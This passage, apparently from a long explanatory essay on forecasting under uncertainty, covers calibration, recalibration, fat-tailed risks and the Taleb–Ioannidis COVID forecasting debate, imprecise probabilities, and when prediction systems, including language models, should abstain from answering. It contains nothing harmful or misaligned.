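The user with a ratio of 5% skips protection that would have halved their expected loss. The user with a ratio of 20% is right to skip it, but has budgeted for only a fifth of the losses that will occur. Only users with ratios between 2% and 10% choose the wrong action. Those just above 2% do worst, paying nearly five times as much as they need to.

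The ECE can easily be small despite this error. If these forecasts are one in twenty of all forecasts and the rest are perfect, the ECE is 0.004. Hu and Wu therefore proposed in 2024 to measure miscalibration by the most that any user could gain from adjusting the forecasts. Gopalan and colleagues showed that no finite number of cases is enough to estimate this gain if users may adjust the forecasts in any way. Estimation becomes feasible if the adjustments may never move a higher forecast below a lower one.

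### Calibration on a finite set of cases

The theorem concerns averages over a population of cases, but users make a limited number of decisions. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains the value of probabilities without referring to a population. He calls forecasts calibrated on a finite set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur. For example, ten forecasts of 30% are calibrated if the event happens three times. A user with the same stakes in all ten cases then knows their total loss in advance, because it doesn't depend on which three cases those are.

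If the stakes differ, the forecasts must be calibrated separately on each set of cases with equal stakes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a storm on each of 100 days, and ten storms come, four on the 90 ordinary days and six on the ten days of a festival. She is calibrated over the 100 days, but the festival's organiser has something to lose only on those ten. The organiser has a cost-loss ratio of 20%, so doesn't protect when the forecast is 10%, and suffers six losses. Protection on all ten days would have cost as much as two losses.

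Höltgen proves that if forecasts are calibrated on every set of cases with equal stakes, the policy with the higher expected utility also gives the higher actual total utility. In his example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day loses 1 unit of utility and getting wet without one loses 3, so carrying it is better when the chance of rain is above 25%. To know this policy's total loss, the user only needs the forecasts to add up to the number of rainy days, both for the days above 25% and for the days below it. To know that no other threshold would have been better, they need forecasts that are calibrated at each stated probability, which is the ordinary definition of calibration. The argument doesn't assume that rain is random, so it would also work in a deterministic world.

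Perdomo and Recht argued in 2025 that calibration is useful mainly for communication, because it gives everyone the same interpretation of a number. Höltgen replied that if two forecasters are equally good at telling cases apart, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. The example with the 2% forecast supports him, since the user who acts at 5% would have halved their loss if the forecaster had said 10% in the same cases.

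### Decisions that someone makes only once

A single forecast of 87% can't be calibrated in Höltgen's sense, because the number of events will be either 0 or 1, not 0.87. He discusses Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation, and doctors who compared her with a different group of women could have given her a different figure. Höltgen thinks she was right to treat it as her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on a model. But a person makes few decisions this serious, and he thinks it is too much to assume that forecasts will be calibrated over so few.

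He suggests judging the policy behind such a decision instead of the decision itself, and he thinks more caution about risk may be sensible when the stakes are high and the cases few. A good record is still some evidence that a method is reliable. If a method's forecasts were too high by 0.2 on average over a large population, at most about 10% of samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 0.05, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. A method that has done well on 500 cases is therefore unlikely to be that far off, provided the new case resembles the old ones.

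A decision that is unique for one person may be one of many for someone else. Suppose 100 towns each have the 16% flood risk and the costs assumed for Grand Forks. Protecting them all costs $10 billion, while 16 floods would cost about $58 billion, so a national government gains from protecting all of them even though 84 towns would not have needed it. An official in one town has no guarantee of gaining. Even the government's gain is uncertain if the towns lie on the same river, because most of them could flood after one blizzard and none would flood in a dry spring.

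### Many outcomes and decision calibration

Distribution calibration is difficult to check or achieve when there are many possible outcomes. If a model gives probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points, it can make 11 different forecasts for a yes-or-no event, 66 for three possible infections and 92,378 for ten. Checking each forecast in the ten-infection case against 100 patients would require more than nine million patients. Zhao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential in the number of outcomes.

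Confidence calibration is far easier to check, but its guarantees cover few decisions. Zhao and colleagues showed that they apply to a user who either names the most likely label or says "I don't know" for a fixed penalty, and who considers all wrong labels equally bad. Suppose the doctor with the three infections has only the targeted and the broad drug. The model is right that 70% of these patients have the first infection, but it has swapped the rates of the other two, which are actually 5% for the second and 25% for the third. The doctor chooses the broad drug and expects an average utility of 4.25. The broad drug is still the better choice, but the average utility is only 1.25.

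*Decision calibration* requires only that the forecasts be right on average within each group of cases that lead to the same action. A doctor with three treatments has three such groups, however many diseases the model covers. Zhao and colleagues proposed a method to achieve this for every user with up to a given number of actions:

1. Look for the way of dividing the forecasts among the actions that gives the largest average errors.
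2. In each part, shift the forecasts by their average error.
3. Repeat until no division gives a large error.

The number of labelled cases this requires grows only moderately with the number of actions and outcomes. But *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) showed that the search is computationally hard even with two actions. Zhao and colleagues use an approximate version in practice.

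One test of recalibration used photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion and a neural network with about 90% accuracy. With the original probabilities, a hospital deciding whether to treat would usually have suffered a much greater loss than it had calculated. After recalibration, the calculated and actual losses nearly matched. In a test with 500 randomly generated loss functions and three actions, the gap between the two losses shrank within about five rounds, but the actual loss fell only slightly. Recalibration helped the hospital plan for losses much more than it helped it choose treatments.

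### Acting on a partly calibrated forecast

Users often can't change how a forecaster trains her model. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) works out what a cautious user should do when a forecast's guarantee is weaker than full calibration. The user considers every relation between forecasts and outcomes that the guarantee allows, and chooses the policy with the highest average utility under the least favorable one. If there is no guarantee, the user ignores the forecast and takes the action with the best worst-case result.

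If a forecast is decision calibrated for the user's problem, the user should act as if it were correct. The forecasts are right on average over the cases where the user takes a given action, so this policy has the same average utility under every relation between forecasts and outcomes that the guarantee allows. One such relation is that the forecasts are entirely correct, and in that case no other policy does better. No other policy can therefore have a better worst case, and this remains true if the forecast has further guarantees.

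A common weaker guarantee is that forecasts are right on average within each bin. With only this guarantee, the user should act on the bin's average. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of 2% and 14% forecasts, and the event happens in 8% of cases. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 5% should protect every time, even when the forecast is 2%.

| True frequency after a 2% forecast | True frequency after a 14% forecast | Average cost at face value | Average cost of always protecting |
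|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 3.5% | 5% |
| 8% | 8% | 6.5% | 5% |
| 14% | 2% | 9.5% | 5% |

The last row is unlikely in practice, since few forecasters rank cases backwards, and a user who has good reason to rule it out can be less cautious. Kiyani and colleagues measured how caution affects utility with models of bicycle rentals and California house prices, using another guarantee, which follows from training with squared error. Under ordinary conditions, the cautious policy had 2% and 4% lower utility than taking the forecasts at face value. When they changed the outcomes to harm the face-value policy as much as the guarantee allowed, the cautious policy had 5% and 7% higher utility. The small loss under ordinary conditions is worth accepting if such changes are at all likely, but the experiment doesn't show how often they happen.

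### Repairing probabilities after training

Forecasters can often correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were badly overconfident. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

Their simplest remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides the raw scores a network gives to the labels by a single number *T* before converting them to probabilities through exponentials. *T* is the number that gives the best logarithmic score on labelled cases the network wasn't trained on. With two labels whose scores are 4 points apart, the network gives the higher one 98%. Setting *T* = 2 reduces the difference to 2 points and the probability to 88%. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

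| Data | Labelled cases used to choose *T* | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 5,000 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| Large photographs, 1,000 classes | 25,000 | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| News articles, 20 topics | 2,259 | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Reuters articles, 8 topics | 1,097 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

A more flexible method that adjusted every combination of labels raised the error on the first dataset to 25%, because it had too many parameters for 5,000 cases. Rare events make the shortage of data worse. If the forecast is 2% but the event happens 10% of the time, 39% of samples of 20 labelled cases would contain the event once or not at all, which is too few times for anyone to notice the error.

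### When the cases change

Recalibration assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to photographs at five intensities. Temperature scaling fitted to clean images worked well for mild distortions, but calibration error rose considerably with stronger ones. On advertising data with scrambled features, the recalibrated model had a worse Brier score than the original. Every method got worse as the data changed, but *ensembles*, which average the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points, held up best, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

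Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), however, found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three recent image models were underconfident on ordinary photographs. Distortion lowers accuracy more than confidence, so it partly cancelled the underconfidence, and the uncorrected models became better calibrated as the images got worse. Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images, reducing one model's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But it also removed the underconfidence that had offset the effect of distortion. At the strongest distortion, another model's ECE was 0.034 higher with the correction than without it.

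In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models and tested them on real changes in data, such as new hospital scanners and different tissue stains. Ensembles again helped, as did starting from large pretrained models. For single models, adding a few unrelated images to the recalibration data helped most. Methods designed for changed data were not necessarily better than simpler ones, and improving calibration on changed data often made it worse on ordinary cases.

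Without labels for the new cases, an analyst cannot directly find the right correction. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, a temperature chosen on clear images barely changed the ECE under cloud (0.403 compared with 0.400). *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) sets the temperature without labels, by matching the model's probabilities on the new cases to those of a second model. This method relies on the second model's confidence, which tends to be somewhat too high on changed data.

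When only the mix of cases has changed, analysts can give more weight to the old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* gives two conditions for this: the same kind of case must still lead to the same outcomes, and the old data must include every kind of case that now occurs. Past floods at Grand Forks would have failed the second condition in 1997, because the river rose higher than in any earlier recorded flood there.

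## Fat tails and probabilities that are themselves unknown

The levee calculation for Grand Forks assumed that forecast errors follow a bell curve and put the best levee height a little above 56 feet. Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom has a similar shape but more probability far from the middle. Scaled to give the same 16% chance of a crest above 52 feet, it gives a 3.4% chance of a crest above 56 feet, compared with 1.0% for the bell curve. The best height rises by only about a foot, but the expected total cost rises from $135 million to about $214 million. A dozen past outlooks are too few to show which curve is right, so a city given a full probability distribution could still badly misjudge its risk.

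The best height changes little because the damage in this example cannot exceed $3.6 billion, however high the river rises. Deaths in epidemics and wars have no comparable limit, and for such quantities the far end of the distribution can matter more than the rest.

### The same 1% chance with very different harms

A distribution has a *fat tail* if the probability of extreme values falls slowly as they get larger. The standard example is the *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance of exceeding a value *x* is (*m*/*x*)ᵃ for any *x* above the minimum *m*. The number *a* is the *tail exponent*, and a smaller exponent means a fatter tail. Doubling *x* divides the chance of exceeding it by eight if *a* = 3, but only by two if *a* = 1.

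Once the quantity has passed a threshold *K*, the chance that it also passes a larger value *x* is (*K*/*x*)ᵃ. Its expected size is then *K* plus the integral of this chance over all *x* above *K*. If *a* is above 1, the integral is *K*/(*a* − 1), so the expected size is *aK*/(*a* − 1).

| Tail exponent *a* | Chance of passing 10*K*, once past *K* | Expected size, once past *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5*K* |
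| 2 | 1% | 2*K* |
| 1.5 | 3% | 3*K* |
| 1.1 | 8% | 11*K* |
| 1 | 10% | infinite |

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance that an epidemic will kill more than 10,000 people. If it does, the expected toll is 15,000 deaths for a power-law tail with an exponent of 3, and 110,000 for an exponent of 1.1. For a bell curve centred on zero, outcomes above the value exceeded 1% of the time average only 1.15 times that value.

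In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) shows that multiplying the probability of passing a high threshold by the harm at that threshold closely approximates the expected harm when tails are thin, but not when they are fat. He concludes that a good record on yes-or-no forecasts does not guarantee good results for someone whose losses depend on the size of the event. For example, if a market rises by 1 point 80% of the time and falls by 10 points otherwise, it loses 1.2 points on average, so a trader can believe it will probably rise and still bet on a fall.

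Averages of past events are a poor guide to fat-tailed quantities. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) estimates that when the tail exponent is about 1.13, an average needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. When the exponent is 1 or less, the average never settles on a stable value, because a single new event can outweigh all the earlier ones combined.

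No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean is finite, but any estimate of it depends almost entirely on a guess about the worst case. For epidemics that kill at least 1,000 people, with an exponent of 0.5, the expected toll is about 5.7 million if the worst possible epidemic would kill 8 billion, and about 565,000 if it would kill 80 million.

Taleb and his co-authors recommend studying the tail exponent instead, which is easier to estimate than the mean. But when the exponent is near 1, a small error in it greatly changes the expected size. With 100 past events above *K* and an estimated exponent of 1.2, the standard error is about 0.12. A 95% interval for the exponent runs from about 0.96 to 1.44, so the expected size could be anything from 3.3*K* to infinity.

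Exponential growth is one source of fat tails. Over 60 days, growth of 10% a day multiplies the number of cases by about 300, and growth of 12% a day by about 900. If the logarithm of an epidemic's size has an exponential distribution, which has a fairly thin tail, the size has a Pareto distribution. A forecaster's distribution for the growth rate can therefore have a thin tail even when the resulting distribution for deaths has no finite mean.

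### The dispute over COVID-19 forecasts

In June 2020, the International Institute of Forecasters published two short statements on the failures of COVID-19 forecasting. In one, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) blamed poor data, the assumption that everyone mixes equally, and models in which small errors grow exponentially, among other causes. One model had predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, and 896 people died. (A later section covers the measured record.)

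An interval from a single model gives a measure of uncertainty but doesn't show how much that measure depends on the choice of model. On 3 June, eight models forecast US deaths for a single week about three weeks ahead. Their central forecasts ranged from 2,419 to 11,190, and their 95% intervals together ran from fewer than 100 deaths to more than 16,000.

In the other statement, Taleb (2020) argues that the forecasters would have been wrong even if their numbers had come true, because a single number can't describe a fat-tailed quantity. The longer paper with Bar-Yam and Cirillo cites an analysis of 72 major epidemics that put the tail exponent for deaths below 1. Taleb and colleagues conclude that when a risk multiplies and threatens a whole system, people should act early and cheaply, without waiting for better data. They compare this to leaving a plane before take-off if one doubts the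 pilot.

Ioannidis and his co-authors responded to Taleb's statement in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), a longer version of their own statement. They wrote that serious modellers already use full distributions for skewed quantities. They also objected that the 72 epidemics were a badly biased sample because they were the most noticed in history, and that the record might be missing thousands of outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths. Taleb and colleagues answered that the study of extremes deliberately leaves out small events, and that the exponent stayed below 1 in random selections of 30 of the 72 epidemics.

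The answer works for outbreaks with a handful of deaths, because they don't affect an exponent estimated above a threshold of 1,000 deaths. It is weaker for missing outbreaks just above the threshold. If historians recorded the largest epidemics but overlooked many that killed a few thousand people, the estimated exponent is too low and the tail looks fatter than it is. Drawing random samples from the same 72 epidemics can't reveal this error.

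Ioannidis and colleagues also asked how extreme a case society should prepare for. Any "worst case" is a point on the distribution, with a chance of perhaps 0.1% or 0.001%, and preparing for it has drawbacks. They argued that anyone who considers extreme outcomes of the disease should also consider extreme outcomes of the response, and cited an estimate that prolonged lockdowns could cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025. This is a strong objection to unlimited precaution, but Taleb and colleagues preferred early border quarantines and masks, and described lockdowns as a consequence of failing to act sooner.

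Both sides rejected point forecasts for such quantities and accepted emergency measures early in a pandemic. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis considered forecasts necessary but unreliable, while Taleb objected to basing decisions on single-valued forecasts at all. Taleb and colleagues quote Andrew Gelman's comment that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard".

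### Tetlock's reply and the answer to it

Taleb and colleagues had also called "superforecasting" a masquerade. This research programme, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, selected and trained unusually accurate forecasters for tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that extreme precaution rests on unstated judgments of probability. Taleb and colleagues admit that some warnings of catastrophe are frivolous, but separating those from the serious ones requires some sense of how likely each is. Without it, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. The argument seems right, since knowing that a process is fat-tailed and multiplicative narrows the list of threats but doesn't rank the ones that remain.

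Tetlock and colleagues concede that their tournament questions concerned events with chances between 10% and 90%, and that nobody had tested whether the same methods help with much rarer ones. Their illustration of the two programmes also suggests that forecasting skill matters less to a very cautious user. To catch half of all threats, superforecasters would raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 31%. If they had to catch 99% of threats, the rates would rise to 90% and 96%.

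Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered by separating the chance of passing a threshold from the expected loss beyond it. If the loss equals the size of the event, the expected loss beyond *K* is *K* times the probability of passing *K*, plus the integral of the probabilities of passing every higher level. For a Pareto distribution with tail exponent *a*, the second part is half as large as the first when *a* = 3 and ten times as large when *a* = 1.1. Small errors in probability can also mean large errors in size. If a probability stated as 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 2%, the corresponding event size varies by a factor of 1.6 when *a* = 3 and by a factor of 16 when *a* = 0.5.

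So the probability of passing a single threshold isn't enough when losses keep growing beyond it, but it still matters. As long as the mean is finite, halving it halves the expected loss beyond the threshold, whatever the exponent. Forecasters could also give probabilities for several thresholds. If the chance of more than 10,000 deaths is 1% and the chance of more than 100,000 is 0.08%, the exponent is 1.1. If the second chance is 0.10% instead, the exponent is 1 and the mean is infinite. Forecasters would need extraordinary skill to tell 0.08% from 0.10%.

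Each side also gave an example of how a better probability might affect decisions. Taleb and colleagues doubted that anyone would act differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues asked what a prudent US president would have done if the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. Under the cost-loss rule, the first change affects only precautions that cost between 15% and 17% of the loss they would prevent. The second affects those that cost between 1% and 10% of that loss, which include many serious measures because a pandemic causes such large losses.

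### Knightian uncertainty and imprecise probabilities

Some decisions have no agreed probability distribution, fat-tailed or otherwise. This problem is usually called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. His *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to such a group. An insurer can pool thousands of houses and turn fires into a fairly steady annual cost, but the founder of a new kind of business has no comparable cases to pool.

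Knight admitted that in a single isolated case, the distinction between a measured probability and a guess makes no difference to what people do. They turn their opinion into odds and treat those odds like any others. He thought people rarely see a case as completely isolated unless their whole fortune or their life is at stake. By his reasoning, people are most likely to treat a guess like a measured probability when the stakes are highest.

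*Imprecise probabilities* are an attempt to avoid this by representing the decision maker's belief as a set of distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. A standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg, is an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "blue or yellow" rather than on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. A set in which the chance of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 can explain both choices as a preference for known odds.

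Such a set of probabilities is often precise enough to act on. The two error spreads considered earlier for Grand Forks gave a 16% or 27% chance of passing 52 feet. A city with a cost-loss ratio of 3% should protect itself in either case. A city with a ratio of 20% should protect itself only if the chance is 27%, so the set alone doesn't settle what it should do.

The philosopher Adam Elga used a pair of bets on one toss of a coin of unknown bias to show how this can go wrong. The first bet wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and the second swaps heads and tails. Someone who judges each bet alone by its worst case refuses both, although together they guarantee a gain of 5. Elga later acknowledged that some decision rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both. But those rules lead to odd choices in other problems.

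A set of probabilities can also be too wide to learn from. If a person's initial range for a hypothesis runs from 0 to 1, ordinary evidence leaves the range unchanged, because it includes the probabilities 0 and 1, which no evidence can change. To learn from evidence, even a very cautious forecaster therefore has to exclude some probabilities at the start.

### Preparing for the worst plausible distribution

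*Distributionally robust optimization* applies the max-min rule to the set of all distributions reasonably close to the observed frequencies. The decision maker chooses the action whose lowest expected utility over that set is highest.

Simeone shows that if the set contains the true distribution with probability 95%, the chosen action's true expected utility has at most a 5% chance of falling below its worst-case value. The corresponding chance for an estimate used without adjustment is about one half. The bound holds because whenever the true distribution is in the set, the expected utility under it can't be lower than the minimum over the set.

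The guarantee requires a wide set when data are scarce. For an event that either happens or doesn't, Simeone's formula gives a set that includes probabilities within about 15 percentage points of the observed frequency with 100 past cases, and within about 5 with 1,000. Suppose a damaging event occurred in 5% of past cases, and protection costs 10% of the loss it would prevent.

| Past cases | Highest plausible probability | Robust action | Expected cost if the true probability is 5% |
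|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | Protect | 10% of the loss |
| 1,000 | 9.7% | Don't protect | 5% of the loss |

With 100 cases, the cautious user pays twice as much as necessary if the observed frequency is right. In return, their expected cost can't exceed 10% of the loss, even if the true probability is 20%.

Some of this caution comes from the shape of the set rather than from real ignorance. With a cost-loss ratio of 3%, the same formula would require more than 2,400 past cases without an event before the user could skip protection, while an exact calculation for yes-or-no events, also at the 95% level, requires only 99. Simeone notes that with large samples, sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of distance, are the least cautious that still control disappointment.

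The method can also recommend tossing a coin, which never helps when the probabilities are known. Suppose patients have one of two diseases, each cured by a different treatment, and the chance of the first disease is between 30% and 70%. Giving everyone the same treatment might cure only 30% of patients, while tossing a coin for each patient would cure 50% on average, whatever the true chance. The method therefore recommends the coin toss, although few hospitals would want to choose treatments that way.

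Fat tails are still a problem in robust optimization. The worst distribution in the set puts as much probability as the set allows on the most harmful outcome. If the harm has no upper limit, every action that leaves people exposed to it looks infinitely bad. The analyst then has to limit either the harm or the probability placed on extreme outcomes, and so still has to decide how extreme a case to prepare for.

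### Whether every action implies a probability

Defenders of precise probabilities reply that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. A city that declines to spend $100 million to prevent a $3.6 billion flood acts as if the chance of the flood were below about 3%. The strongest part of Tetlock's argument is that others can't criticize an unstated probability or check it against what happens.

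But the decision shows only whether the city's probability is above or below 3%, and it would be the same at 0.1% as at 2%. Ellsberg's example shows that a pattern of choices may not match any probability. Being forced to name a figure also doesn't give a person a reason for it. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that demanding a determinate value in such cases means "advocating false precision".

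The economist Charles Manski makes a related criticism of policy research. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2020), he objects that economists and other researchers commonly report point predictions and estimates with a certainty that isn't credible. Economists often explain this practice by the incentives researchers face. Manski examines that defence and concludes that the practice is appealing in limited contexts at most. His earlier *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* lists several forms of it, including "dueling certitudes" and "wishful extrapolation".

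Manski mainly criticizes single-number predictions, but a precise distribution can have the same fault. A forecaster might report a 16% chance of flooding without saying that she assumed a standard deviation of 3 feet. If she adds that a wider spread would give 27%, users whose decision thresholds are near those figures know to be careful.

### Scenarios and robust decision making

Planners who distrust probabilities often use *scenario planning*, in which they describe a few plausible futures and ask how a plan would fare in each. *Spatio-Temporal COVID-19 Modeling* (2026), a systematic review, recommends scenario analysis alongside probabilistic forecasts. It found that models fitted to earlier variants of the virus were poor at predicting abrupt changes such as the arrival of Omicron.

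Scenarios help people think about changes that their data don't contain, but the choice of scenarios can decide the result. Suppose Grand Forks can build a levee to 52, 54, 56 or 58 feet, and wants to minimize its largest regret across the scenarios. If the highest crest considered is 55 feet, it will choose 56 feet. Adding a crest of 57 feet changes the choice to 58, however unlikely that crest is, while leaving it out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

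*Robust decision making*, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, reduces this dependence by simulating plans in hundreds or thousands of futures. Analysts look for the conditions in which a plan fails, revise the plan, and then ask how likely those conditions would have to be for the revision to justify its extra cost. Unlike distributionally robust optimization, the method doesn't require a set of distributions at the start or automatically choose the action with the best worst case.

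A 56-foot levee at Grand Forks fails if the river crests above 56 feet. Building to 58 feet costs another $50 million, which is worthwhile if the chance of a crest between 56 and 58 feet is above 1.4%. The bell curve puts that chance at 0.9% and the *t* distribution puts it at 1.6%, so the better height depends on which curve officials accept. Choosing the wrong height costs relatively little in this case. Building to 58 feet wastes about $20 million if the bell curve is right, and stopping at 56 feet adds about $6 million to the expected cost if the *t* distribution is right.

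## When a system should decline to answer

A program that reads scans or answers questions can often decline a case and leave it to a person, whereas a city beside a rising river has to act on whatever forecast it has. *Selective prediction* means answering only when confidence is high enough. It requires a measure of confidence for each case, because a best guess alone gives no basis for deciding which answers to withhold.

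### Chow's rule

In 1957, C. K. Chow studied when a machine that recognises characters should decline to answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and declining scores zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). This is above zero when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), so the system should answer only above that threshold. If *k* is 9, the threshold is 0.9. If *k* is zero, the threshold is also zero, so the system should guess whenever it has any chance of being right.

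*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent scale that makes the threshold easy to see. For a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore has an expected score of *p* − 0.85, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.85.

The rule works only if the stated confidence is accurate. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points, and a model gives its answers a 95% chance of being right when only 80% of them are. Its stated confidence implies an average gain of 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 points per answer, but its actual average is 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1 point, so it would score better by declining to answer. With a penalty of 3, the same model would still gain 0.2 points per answer, so overconfidence does the most harm when the penalty for a wrong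 answer is high.

Chow's rule also treats all wrong answers as equally bad. If some mistakes are much worse than others, confidence in the top label isn't enough to decide whether to answer. Declining is then one more action to compare by expected utility, like the doctor's three treatments.

### The curve of error rate against answer rate

Suppose a system faces 1,000 cases. It is right on 98% of the 600 it is most confident about, on 90% of the next 300 and on 60% of the last 100. The *answer rate* is the share of cases it answers. (Many papers call this "coverage".)

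| Answer rate | Errors | Accuracy on answered cases | Score if *k* = 1 | Score if *k* = 9 | Score if *k* = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82 | 91.8% | 836 | 180 | −640 |
| 90% | 42 | 95.3% | 816 | 480 | 60 |
| 60% | 12 | 98.0% | 576 | 480 | 360 |

The best answer rate depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the system should answer every case. With a penalty of 19, it should answer only the easiest 600. With a penalty of 9, answering the middle 300 cases doesn't change the expected score, because the system's accuracy on them is exactly at the threshold for answering.

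Plotting the error rate among answered cases against the share of cases answered gives a curve that shows every available trade-off between the two. Researchers often summarise this curve by the area under it. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, calculate that area by averaging the error rates for the most confident case, the two most confident cases, and so on up to the full set.

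Real curves can be much flatter or much steeper than this one. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) gives these error rates for two language models, Qwen and Jais:

| Model and language | All answered | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 43.9% | 38.6% | 30.8% | 21.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 57.0% | 53.7% | 49.3% | 44.3% | 35.4% |
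| Jais, English | 63.1% | 61.5% | 59.0% | 55.1% | 44.8% |
| Jais, Arabic | 69.2% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 63.4% | 54.3% |

If Qwen declines four in five English questions, its remaining answers are about as reliable as a penalty of 9 for wrong answers requires. Jais is still wrong on more than half of the Arabic questions where it has the highest confidence, so no threshold in this range makes its Arabic answers safe to use.

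### Ranking sets the curve, calibration sets the cut

A system needs two separate abilities to decline well. It has to give higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, and this ranking alone determines the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate on answered cases against the share of cases answered. It also has to be calibrated, so that a confidence threshold of 0.9 excludes answers with less than a 90% chance of being right.

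Luo and colleagues point out that a model can be well calibrated without being able to rank its answers by reliability, and vice versa. In the example with 1,000 cases, a model that gave 91.8% confidence to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but it could only choose at random which ones to decline. A model that gave 60%, 55% and 51% to the three groups would rank them correctly but answer nothing under a penalty of 9. The second model is far easier to repair, because a few hundred labelled cases would show how often it is right at each confidence level.

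Raising the confidence threshold for answering can't increase the error rate if less confident answers are never more accurate on average than more confident ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves this and calls the condition "rank-calibration". The condition is mild, but some groups of cases violate it badly.

Recalibration usually doesn't change the curve of accuracy against answer rate. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, note that if an adjustment keeps cases in the same order of confidence, the system accepts the same cases at each answer rate. Temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly when there are more than two labels, but in their tests on photographs in 100 classes, it improved calibration and barely moved the curve. Ensembles of five networks, which do reorder cases, improved the curve most.

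Terven and colleagues found the same with trivia questions. They trained a separate model to judge whether a language model's answers were right. Averaged over two thresholds, the answer rate rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the share of wrong answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Using the same training labels only to rescale the original confidence score did not help.

### Where performance is lost

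An ideal system would decline its wrong answers before any right one. In the example it could answer 918 of the 1,000 cases without error, whereas the actual system makes 42 errors in 900. Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to five sources:

| Source | What goes wrong | Remedy they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the task | The input doesn't settle the answer, or the label is wrong | Repeated labelling, training that tolerates noise |
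| Limited model | The model misses patterns that a better one would find | A larger model, or training on a stronger model's outputs |
| Ranking error | Wrong answers get more confidence than right ones | Ensembles, or a separate predictor of correctness |
| Few evaluation cases | Chance affects the threshold and the measured accuracy | More validation data |
| Imperfect training and changed data | The model falls short of its best fit, or meets unfamiliar cases | Training and reweighting for the new data |

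Repeated labelling can correct wrong labels, but it can't help when the scan itself is ambiguous. The sources also overlap, since a better model usually ranks its answers better too. The list is therefore a guide to what to try rather than an exact account.

The paper's bound on the gap also needs a correction. For yes-or-no questions, its formula for the limited-model term is zero whenever the model answers yes, even if yes is wrong. If the true answer is yes only 10% of the time, a model that always answers yes would violate the bound. Defining the term as the difference in accuracy between the best possible answer and the model's answer fixes this.

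### Guaranteeing an error rate

A threshold that gave 2% errors on past cases may give more on new ones, because someone chose it for looking good on those cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose one that keeps the error rate among answered cases below a target with high probability:

1. Sort labelled cases that the model was not trained on by its confidence.
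2. Try a threshold and count the errors above it.
3. Use the binomial distribution to find the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors.
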